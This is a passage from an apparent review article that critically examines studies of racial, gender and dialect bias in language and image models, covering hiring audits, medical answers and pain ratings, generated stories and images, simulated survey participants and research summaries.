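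### Side-by-side comparison and stated identity

The models in Törnberg's dialect experiment received texts in batches of ten that mixed the two varieties, which may have made the gaps larger. Kondapally and colleagues tested this kind of effect with 2,019 pairs, each consisting of a real AAE tweet and a mainstream English translation by paid workers. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, first separately and then next to its translation.

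All three models rated the AAE tweets less favourably even when given them separately. The largest differences were in traits like articulation, where the average gap was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of the gaps. Side-by-side comparison increased most of the differences. For DeepSeek, they grew by 52% on average. Naming the dialects increased them further for DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model, but only in side-by-side comparisons. In other versions of Llama, comparison did not consistently increase the bias.

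However, the translations may be tidier than what people would have tweeted, so some of the gap in articulation could come from comparing quick messages with careful paraphrases.

Haq and Saldías tested dialect and stated identity separately. They asked Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen model to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user claimed to be a white, Black or Singaporean man, and in others the user wrote in African American English or Singaporean English without stating an identity. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white, while Qwen never refused.

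Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers safety training and that writing in dialect avoids it. The first claim has some support, but only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In nearly all the others, it asked for the full prompt or did something similar, which is a natural response to half a sentence. The second claim is doubtful for AAE. Gemma failed in this milder way 630 times when users said they were Black, 116 times when they wrote in AAE and 95 times when they wrote in mainstream English with no identity stated. The drop seems to come from leaving out the biography, since writing in AAE didn't reduce these failures any further.

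### Dutch street language

Most of this research is about American English. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed in cities among young people from several migrant communities. It borrows many words from other languages, such as "doekoe" (money) from Sranan, a language of Suriname. Seven models assigned each word in lists of Straattaal and standard Dutch words to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. The score ran from −1 to 1, as in Bai and colleagues' test.

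All seven models linked Straattaal with names that suggest a migration background, with scores ranging from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.80 for GPT-5.1 and 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate prejudice, because Straattaal did develop among the children of migrants, and a model can't link a variety with anyone unless it can recognise that variety. The models also rated Straattaal less harshly than people did. Dutch participants rated it 44 points worse than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale, while Claude and GPT-5.1 rated it 6 and 10 points worse.

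Researchers often say that word association tests measure implicit bias, meaning automatic bias that people may not endorse. Oldenhof and colleagues gave a short version of the models' test to 40 Dutch speakers. In 100 of 160 attempts, people assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other name. They had apparently noticed the two kinds of word and deliberately applied a rule. So even in people, an indirect question doesn't guarantee an automatic answer, and it is unclear whether the distinction between automatic and deliberate answers applies to language models at all.

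### Why hiring experiments disagree

Hiring experiments have produced results in almost every direction. The first four rows of the table are experiments that Young and Matthews summarise.

| Experiment | Cue | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 prompt templates | Name | Give advice about a person | Worse for women and minorities, and worst for Black women |
| Hiring emails | Name | Write to an applicant | White applicants favoured over Hispanic ones, depending on the prompt |
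| 750,000 prompts | Name | Recommend hiring and pay | White women favoured |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Assess applications for jobs, loans and medical care | None of 36 planned comparisons significant |
| Bai and colleagues | Stated race | Assign two jobs to two people | White candidate favoured for the executive job |
| Törnberg, names | Name | Say whether a person is hireable | Black, Arab and Asian names favoured |
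| Törnberg, dialect | Dialect | Say whether a person is hireable | AAE speakers penalised by all 19 models |

The results conflict partly because the studies give models different tasks. A model that scores Emily at 7.1 and Lakisha at 7.0 shows almost no bias in its ratings, but it will put Emily first every time if it has to rank them. In a preregistered study, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the choice between rating and ranking had effects about as large as those of the applicants' names.

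The wording of the prompt also affects bias. The bias in hiring emails changed from one prompt to another, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the language of a job posting can trigger racial and gender bias in six open models. The choice of cue affects the results as well. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so an auditor could find bias against a group with one cue and in its favour with another.

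Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected for names, which would explain why the same 19 models favoured Black names and penalised AAE. People easily notice when a model scores "Lakisha" below "Emily", so developers are under strong pressure to fix it, but a penalty for dialect is harder to spot. This explanation is a guess, since nobody outside the companies has observed the training. The favouritism was also modest. Arab names gained 7.6 percentage points, Black names gained 3.1 and Hispanic names gained nothing. The gap for Black names was not significant in any of the 19 models individually.

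Most of these experiments differ in task, prompt, cue and model at once, so the explanations are plausible but mostly untested. The experiments do show that there is no general answer to whether language models discriminate against women or Black applicants. An employer can only find out by testing the model it uses with its own prompt and real job requirements, whereas Törnberg's texts mention no job.

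### False biology in medical answers

Unlike most hiring prompts, some medical questions are about what race is, and models' answers can be openly essentialist. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) put nine questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude, five times each. Almost all the models described race as a social construct when asked about its genetic basis, but all four described a nonexistent difference when asked how Black and white skin differ in thickness.

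Other answers were just as inconsistent. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and older equations included an adjustment for Black patients. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the adjustment and justified it with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass. Claude wrote in one answer that race has no biological validity, then added that race reflects "many subtle genetic influences accumulated over long periods".

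The models did better on the most notorious claims. All of them answered that Black and white people's brains do not differ in size, and GPT-4 correctly answered every time that the two groups have the same pain threshold. Claude sometimes gave a biological explanation for a supposed difference in pain. Bard answered that there was no difference but made unsupported claims about Black patients' cultural beliefs.

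One set of questions tested the effect of mentioning race. The models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black man or woman, but they gave race-based answers about kidney function whether or not it mentioned race. American medicine used race-based equations for a long time, so the models could have learned them from older textbooks without any general theory of race. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected the models' answers on well-known controversies and missed the rest. This is consistent with the models' answers, which were right in their general statements about race but wrong in the details.

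With 45 answers per model, the study shows that these errors happened but gives only a rough idea of how often. The models date from 2023, so the study can't show whether current models still make these errors.

### From false beliefs to pain ratings

In a 2016 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, half of the white medical students and junior doctors accepted some false claims about racial biology, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They gave each model the age, sex and year of training of the 222 human participants and had it answer in their place.

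Gemini Pro rated 24% of the false claims as at least possibly true, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. Neither the models nor the trainees rated Black and white patients' pain differently overall, but the more false claims a rater accepted, the lower the odds that a Black patient would get a high pain rating relative to a white one.

Deb and Rodman conclude that models underestimate Black patients' pain when they express false beliefs. The evidence for this is weak because the estimate pools the models with human trainees, who may account for much of the effect. The estimate is also very imprecise (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). The finding that pain ratings did not differ overall is at least as important.

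Young and Matthews ran a much larger test in November 2026. They used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, an existing collection written by a clinician. The patient was a man or a woman of one of four races, and the prompt either stated the patient's race and gender or gave only a name. They tested 17 models, including members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, some with reasoning both on and off.

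None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction across the whole study. For pain ratings, the researchers also used an equivalence test to show that any difference was small. This test requires the whole confidence interval to fall inside a chosen margin. Every difference was within one point on a ten-point scale, and on the Q-Pain cases 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point. Names made no more difference than stated race, although the researchers had expected names to reveal a bias that stating race would hide. Ratings for women and men did not differ in any consistent direction.

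Six comparisons were significant after a weaker correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, also offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

The results for opioids are less certain. The first part of the study, which tested four small models on six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The larger part showed that 229 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were within 10 points, but could not show this for the other nine. The cases may also have been too easy to reveal bias, which may be more likely when the right treatment is unclear. More than half of the model settings tested on Q-Pain offered opioids to at least 95% of white men.

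This is still good evidence that recent models do not simply copy the racial gap in human pain treatment, at least in short written cases. The recommended dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. For a white man, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings.

Real medical notes are longer and messier, and they could introduce bias through details other than race. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage in which race did not change a patient's priority, but homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use changed it in harmful ways. If doctors record such details more often for Black patients, an experiment that changes only the race label would miss the harm, just as one that changes only a name misses a penalty for career breaks.

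### Childhood obesity with all else equal

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a more direct question and got a less reassuring result. In *Same child, different risk*, they asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one respect, such as race, sex or family income, and the researchers told the chatbots that all other conditions were equal. The questions covered six topics, including diet, sleep and genetics, and the researchers asked each one three times.

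Most of the models described Black and Hispanic children as having a higher risk than white children on most topics. The models selected the poorer child in 40 of 42 decisions about income. The Western models tended to select the rural child over the urban one, while the Chinese models tended to do the reverse. The answers to neutral questions, which mentioned no group, contained no stigmatising language.

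One possible justification for the models' answers about race is that Black and Hispanic children in the United States have higher rates of obesity, though researchers explain much of that difference by circumstances such as income, neighbourhood and access to healthy food. If all those circumstances are equal, they give no reason to choose the Black child. The reason would have to be either something about the child's nature or an effect of being Black that the prompt doesn't mention, such as discrimination. The answer about income doesn't raise this problem, because poverty is itself a circumstance.

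This makes the experiment one of the few that come close to testing for essentialism. It falls short because a model may have ignored the phrase "all other conditions are equal" and repeated the national statistics. The question "Which child has a higher risk?" also encourages the model to pick one, although the researchers accepted "equal" as an answer. They could learn more by asking for the reason and counting how often a model cites genes, neighbourhoods or discrimination.

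### Talent, effort and luck

*Talent or Luck?* asks for reasons directly. Its 140,000 prompts describe a person who succeeds or fails, for example by winning a mathematics competition, and the model chooses between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The prompts vary the person's name and group. From the probabilities that the model gives the four answers, the researchers calculate

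d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck).

The score is positive when the model attributes the outcome mostly to the person and negative when it attributes the outcome mostly to circumstances. For example, if a model explaining a woman's success assigns probabilities of 0.4 to effort, 0.2 to ability, 0.1 to an easy task and 0.3 to luck, the score is 0.2.

A study of Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B concluded that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but its detailed results are much more mixed. The models attributed outcomes to the person more often for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men of the same groups. They mostly attributed outcomes to circumstances for both white and Black men. They often blamed failure on the person if that person was Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean, which doesn't follow any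 obvious line between dominant and marginalised groups.

Some patterns appeared only when a prompt described two people. Qwen then tended to attribute East Asian people's success to luck or an easy task, whoever the other person was. All three models blamed a person's failure more on that person when the other person had failed too. As with side-by-side dialect ratings, describing two people together can reveal a bias that testing one at a time misses.

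The score also hides the difference between ability and effort, which matters most for essentialism. Suppose a model explains men's success by ability 60% of the time and by effort 20%, and reverses those figures for women. Its explanations fit a familiar stereotype about inner nature, that men are talented and women are hard-working. But because the score combines ability and effort, both groups get 0.6 and the measure shows no bias. The researchers acknowledge that analysing the two separately could reveal patterns that the combined score conceals. They also limited the models to four reasons, none of which was discrimination, money or help from others, so the models could not give a structural explanation.

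## Comparing generated stories, images and simulated people with real ones

A multiple-choice question about stereotypes usually has a right answer, so developers can train a model to give it. In many questions on BBQ, a standard test of this kind, a short text mentions two people without showing which one did something, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ. But when Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had that model and 22 others write stories for *StereoTales*, all 23 produced patterns that people judged to be harmful stereotypes.

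A stereotype may be visible only across many generated stories, even when no single story is wrong. Writing a story also requires the model to fill in details that nobody asked about, such as a character's schooling or religion, so researchers can find stereotypes they didn't think to test for.

### Real people, training data or an equal split

Counting characters means little without a comparison. Researchers can compare a model's output with real base rates to see whether it gives a false picture of the world, or with the training data to see whether the model added anything to what it learned. They can also compare it with an equal split, which is mostly an ideal, though it is close to the real base rate when the prompt asks only for "a person".

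The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image generators in mid-2025 with 75 prompts about people at work. The table compares the 965 resulting images with American labour statistics and with an equal split.

| Type of job | Men in images | Men in real jobs | Gap from real jobs | Gap from equal split |
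|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 points | +43.0 points |
| Not stereotyped | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 points | +18.3 points |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 points | −27.5 points |

For every job in the table, the models drew a higher share of men than really do the work. Contreras concludes that the models amplify gender stereotypes relative to real jobs, but this is true only of the stereotypically male jobs. In the stereotypically female ones, the share of men was slightly too high, which weakened the stereotype, though the same images look heavily stereotyped when judged against an equal split.

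The labour figures are approximate because Contreras had four language models look them up. Contreras's company makes the testing tool. The overall share of men ranged from 47% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73% for Recraft V3. Each model produced at most 75 images, so small differences between models mean little.

### StereoTales

Most of the StereoTales researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and so has an interest in finding failures. They have released their data and code, so others can check the results. Their method has five steps.

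1. A prompt gives the main character one attribute, such as being non-binary, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 attributes with 36 situations makes 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated so that the set exists in ten languages.
2. Each of the 23 models writes a story of about 200 words for every prompt, which makes about 650,000 stories.
3. Three other language models read each story and extract the character's profile on 19 dimensions, including age, job, income and religion.
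4. Statistical tests check whether an attribute the model added depends on the one in the prompt, and which particular pairings are unusually common.
5. The researchers keep a pairing only if it is at least twice as frequent as chance would make it.

The measure in the last step is called lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b),

where a is the attribute in the prompt and b is one that the model added. Suppose that 30% of non-binary characters work in the arts, compared with 10% of characters of all genders. The lift is then 3, and the pairing counts.

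This procedure found 1,580 pairings, many of them harmless, such as farmers living in the countryside. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate whether pairings reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each pairing, and it counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. When the researchers pooled the languages, each model produced 20 to 45 harmful pairings.

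The clearest result on gender is that all 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries disproportionately often, on average at 2.9 times the rate expected by chance, according to the results page by Le Jeune and colleagues. Ten of the models also made high-income characters Jewish at least twice as often as expected by chance.

These comparisons are between stories by the same model. They show that the model treats being non-binary as a clue to a person's job, which is the first sign of essentialist behaviour. They don't show that it exaggerates, because non-binary people may really be more likely to work in the arts. The raters also judged whether each pattern was common in reality, but their opinions can't replace a base rate.

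The "twice as frequent" rule is also bad at catching stereotypes about women. A share can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed 1 / P(b). If half of a model's characters are women, the model could make every secretary a woman and still score only 2. GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its characters women, while GPT-5 Mini made about 60% of its characters men. If those shares hold in the stories about jobs, GPT-5.4 couldn't score above 1.67 for linking any job with women. This limit may be part of the reason only six of the 23 models passed the threshold for making administrative workers women. The rule is much more sensitive to rare attributes, such as being non-binary or Jewish.

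About half of the harmful pairings that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so testing only in English would miss many of them. The British raters, about 90% of whom were white, may have missed others that are offensive mainly outside Britain.

Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the 23 models to rate the pairings. The models' ratings broadly agreed with people's, though the models rated gender pairings as slightly more harmful than people did. So the models can recognise these stereotypes and still write them, as one would expect after preference tuning.

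### Animals without a stated gender

Stories about talking animals are a good test of which gender models default to, because a bear in a story can be "he", "she" or "it". *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) gave six models the beginning of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The study varied the animal, the place and the randomness of the output, and collected 23,800 continuations. The animal was female in 2.2% of them and male in 40.6%. The rest used "it" or repeated the animal's name.

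The researchers could compare this with human writing, because 1,327 people had continued nearly the same story in an earlier survey. The last column of the table counts only the animals that had a gender and gives the share that were female.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
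| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording seems fair but helps to erase female characters. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

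The table only weakly supports the idea that neutral wording explains the low share of female animals. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, but it had the second-highest share of female animals, and the female share among its gendered animals was close to the human one. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had hardly any female animals. There is stronger evidence that most of these models almost always use "he" when they give an animal a gender. An auditor who counted only how often a model avoids gender would miss this.

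People are not a neutral standard either. The survey respondents, who were readers of the data journalism site The Pudding, made animals male about three times as often as female. In 300 popular children's books that Walsh had also studied, most of the common animals were usually male, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. The models mostly avoided giving cats and birds a gender, so their stories left out some of the few female characters that books contain.

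The survey covered only stories about a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. In those stories, 2.8% of animals were female and 31.6% were male. Both shares were lower than people's, the female share by about four fifths and the male share by about one fifth.

### Invented patients

Medicine has better base rates than fiction because researchers have published figures on who gets which disease. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, invent American patients for each of 18 conditions. They ran ten prompts per condition, 100 times each on both models, which produced 36,000 short case histories. They subtracted each group's share of real patients from its share of invented ones. If 60% of invented HIV patients were Black and the real figure was 40%, the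 difference would be +20 percentage points.

| Measure | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference, Black patients | +44 points | +31 points |
| Median difference, white patients | −8 points | −21 points |
| Median difference, Hispanic patients | −14 points | −9 points |
| Median difference, Asian patients | −5 points | −4 points |
| Conditions more than 20 points off for some race | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
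| Conditions more than 20 points off for gender | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Both models tended to amplify the gender imbalance among real patients, giving even more cases to whichever gender already has more. The differences are much too large to be explained by small errors in the published figures.

The models' written reasoning suggests how it happens. In a sample of 20 case histories, DeepSeek-R1 justified its choice of patient by noting that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but it never mentioned a percentage. This confuses a group's risk with its share of the patients. If a group makes up 13% of the population and has three times everyone else's risk of a disease, it will have 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.87), or 31%, of the cases. Most patients don't belong to the group, even though the disease is more common in it, so a model that picks a member of the group every time overstates the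 group's share of patients as 100%.

A teacher who generates a hundred cases for medical students will give them a distorted idea of whom to test for the disease, though a typical patient may be a reasonable choice for someone who wants one textbook case. The authors suggest that reasoning may make the problem worse, because the model brings up the association before it writes. GPT-4's median difference for Black patients was only +15 points in an earlier study, but Docking and colleagues took that figure from the published paper and did not rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts.

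These results are compatible with Young and Matthews's finding that recent models rated Black and white patients' pain almost equally, because a model can treat patients described to it alike and still invent a skewed set of patients.

### Pictures of workers

Research on image generators began with similar comparisons. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts about jobs in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced pictures closer to historical stereotypes than to the current workforce. That same year, Luccioni and colleagues tested about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other models and found that men and white people dominated the pictures.

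*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, using 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations generated with four versions, the newest from 2024. Men appeared in 76% of the pictures. Compared with American labour statistics, women were underrepresented by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 in the later SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Progress was uneven, and SDXL, a very widely used version, was the worst.

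A general tendency to depict men explains more of the pattern in these models' images than exaggerated stereotypes do, as with the commercial models that Contreras tested. Men made up 58% of the people shown in jobs that women have traditionally held. About 82% of American social workers are women, but only about 20% of the social workers SDXL drew were women. A model that amplified the stereotype would have drawn almost no men in that job.

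Newer image generators still often default to men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that 71% of the 1,600 people GPT Image 1.5 drew from neutral prompts were men. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 with 25 prompts based on university lectures. Pictures of one person usually showed a light-skinned man, while pictures of groups were generally balanced and diverse.

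Developers may have worked harder on pictures of groups, but the difference could also arise without that effort. A team picture can include several kinds of people, whereas a portrait shows only one, and if the model usually picks the most likely option, it will draw a man nearly every time. An audit based on group pictures alone would therefore pass a model that makes almost every lone programmer a man. About 74% of American computer science graduates are men, so a male majority in the single portraits is realistic, but showing almost no women would not be.

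For race, the choice of population matters even more. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026) compares faces from eight Western and Chinese models with the world's population. It uses total variation distance, the share of faces that would have to change category to match the real distribution. Excluding the worst model, the distance for race ranged from 0.23 to 0.74, so nearly a quarter of even the best model's faces would have to change category. But a model whose faces matched the population of the United States would also do badly on this test, because that country's racial mix differs from the world's.

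In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this ambiguity by including a job, place or surname in each prompt for a picture of a person. They compared pictures from three models with American census figures for the same job, place or surname. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two models did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo matched the census least closely overall but produced the widest range of skin tones. A developer who wanted pictures to match the census would therefore rank the models differently from one who wanted variety. Mucher and colleagues don't say which result would count as unbiased, because they regard that as a question of values.

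Their comparison also mixes two of the meanings of race that Hanna and colleagues distinguish. The census records how people classify themselves, while a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the race of the people in the pictures based on their appearance. That difference could explain some of the gap.

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) found that the links between race, gender and 17 occupations in Sora's videos mirrored the real demographics of those jobs, as did the links for seven awards. As with word embeddings, Sora could still exaggerate the differences between groups while closely matching the overall pattern.

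### When prompts and captions don't match

Comparing generated images with training data is also difficult because the auditor has to decide which training pictures correspond to the prompt. Because of reporting bias, captions often mention gender only when it is unusual, as in "female engineer". A prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and the pictures with those captions may show a different mix of people from pictures of engineers overall.

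Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures of engineers, 700 of men and 300 of women. The captions call 150 of the women "female engineers" and everyone else just "engineers". Women are then 150 of the 850 people with the plain caption, or 18%. A model that learns this perfectly will draw women 18% of the time when asked for an engineer. An auditor who compares that with the 30% in the whole collection will report 12 percentage points of amplification, even though the model has exactly reproduced the proportion of women in the pictures with the plain caption.

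A fairer test would compare the generated images only with training images whose captions are worded like the prompt. If the gap disappears, the model isn't amplifying the imbalance in its training data, and better captions may help more than changes to the training method. Either way, a user who asks for an engineer still gets a man 82% of the time.

Comparisons with the workforce can go wrong in a similar way. Gupta and Brown's prompt "cleaner" could mean a janitor or a hotel maid. About 29% of janitors are women, and about 89% of hotel maids. Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners in the pictures, which is 9 to 21 percentage points below their share of janitors and 69 to 81 points below their share of maids. "Scientist" is just as vague, since it covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. Women made up 1% to 18% of the scientists in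 the pictures, which is 2 to 19 points below their share of physicists and 57 to 74 points below their share of psychologists. For both words, women are underrepresented whichever job is used for comparison, but the size of the gap depends on that choice.

### Speaking as a member of a group

A model could match every base rate and still make the members of a group too similar. This matters most when researchers or companies replace survey participants with a model and tell it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray* that the way models learn causes two errors.

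The first is misportrayal. Web text rarely identifies its author's race or gender, so a model has little chance to learn how Asian Americans write when they aren't writing about being Asian. The phrase "an Asian person" mostly appears in text about Asian people, and outsiders wrote much of that text. A model told to speak as an Asian person may therefore produce what outsiders imagine such a person would say.

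The second error is flattening, in which less common views within a group disappear. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because training rewards a model for the more likely answer. That isn't quite right for basic training, since a well-trained model matches the frequencies in its text and should still give the less common views some of the time. Flattening therefore needs a further cause, and preference tuning is a good candidate because it rewards answers that raters like without rewarding a range of opinions.

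To test both predictions, the researchers recruited 3,200 people and compared their answers with those of four models, including GPT-4. The study covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender. Some participants described their own views and experience, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. This let the researchers check whether a model's answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

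How often models misportrayed a group depended on the group and the question. When models answered as a white person about what being white is like, their answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to white people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons, across four models and six measures. The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On political questions, models answering as women were closer to outsiders' imitations in 26 of 48 comparisons. The effect disappeared when models judged whether a message was offensive.

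The result for white people still fits the theory, because white Americans seldom mention being white, so text that uses the label often comes from other people. A test with names supports the theory more directly. A name usually appears with text that its owner wrote, so a prompt with a name like Darnell Pierre should produce more authentic answers than one with the label "Black man". It often did for Black men and women, though the answers still didn't fully match those of real participants. Names helped less for white people.

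Some misportrayals were absurd. Asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. It opened answers with "Hey girl!" when portraying a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when portraying a white man. Such answers imply that identity shapes everything a person says, which is close to essentialism even without an explicit theory of race.

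The evidence for flattening was more consistent. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than real members of the group. When the researchers sorted the answers to a question into five positions, a hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. The researchers suspect the models' alignment training, which would fit with preference tuning being a cause. But a model whose developers had removed moralising examples from its tuning data also gave less varied answers than people did, so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

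Making the output more random didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4's text turned into nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. All four models date from 2023, but the authors expect the two errors to persist in any model trained in the same way. The argument applies less directly to simulated people built from interviews with real individuals, because they rely less on a group label.

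### Are minorities portrayed as more alike?

*Homogeneity bias* means portraying the members of one group as more alike than the members of another, which is different from flattening every group equally. Lee, Montgomery and Lai looked for it in GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024). They had the model write 52,000 very short texts, such as biographies and love stories, about men and women from four American racial or ethnic groups. They turned each text into an embedding and measured the cosine similarity of every pair of texts written for the same prompt.

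Texts about Black Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.04 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and among white Americans there was no gender difference. Two of the stories about Black men, for example, were flattering but highly similar. Both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and described a man who overcame stereotypes.

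A later test by two of the same researchers complicates the result. Embeddings come from another model, which may itself represent texts about minorities as more alike than they are. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore used a measure that needs no embeddings. GPT-4 completed sentences about people with different names, for example by supplying the sport that someone was playing. The researchers then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen answers would differ:

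P_d = 1 − Σ p_i²,

where p_i is the share of answers that give sport i. If 80% of the answers for a group are basketball and 20% are football, the chance is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. If five sports are equally common, it is 0.8.

The bias no longer had a consistent direction. Across 18 situations, GPT-4's answers were less varied for Black people in ten and for white people in eight. They were less varied for men in nine situations and for women in eight. When Lee and Lai repeated the test with GPT-3.5, only one of 72 comparisons was consistent with the original result.

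Lee and Lai suggest that the earlier finding may reflect bias in the embedding models. That is possible, although the finding held with six alternative embeddings, which could share a bias. The two tests also measure different things. GPT-3.5 could give Black characters many different sports and still write the same story about prejudice for each of them. Counting repeated phrases and plots in the original stories would be a good way to test Lee and Lai's explanation, because it requires no embeddings.

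The dispute extends beyond social groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports repeating a well-known measurement of how similar language models' answers are. Newer models also had high similarity scores, but the paper disputes that these scores show the answers are so uniform. Even unrelated words can have high cosine similarity in some embeddings, so a high score alone is weak evidence that answers are alike. Wang and colleagues' comparison with real participants is stronger because they also used measures that don't depend on embeddings.

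### From findings to generics

Models can also make people seem more alike when summarising research. If a study finds that 60% of the women in a sample preferred one treatment, a summary might reduce this to "women prefer" that treatment. Readers may then apply the claim to nearly all women.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it turned a quantified result into a generic, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. The first change was the most common.

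Newer models often did worse. In tests of ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, the number of texts with such broad conclusions rose by 26 to 73 for every 100 originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. But Claude's summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

Asking for accuracy could make broad conclusions more common. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o produced broad conclusions for 65 of 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had them. With a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies, it did so for 80. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the least random output setting than at a typical one.

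Peters and Chin-Yee tested scientific texts in general, not texts about race or gender, and a generalisation about a drug doesn't stereotype anyone. Models may be more careful when generalising about women or Black people, because raters are more likely to object to those generalisations. Researchers could test this by having models summarise studies of group differences and counting how many percentages and references to the sample remain in the summaries.

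## Failures in public products and effects on the people who see them

In August 2026, users typed "I'm alone with a" into Google, followed by a nationality. The AI answer gave friendly tips for some nationalities and advice about emergencies for others. The users' test was much like a researcher's name-swapping experiment.

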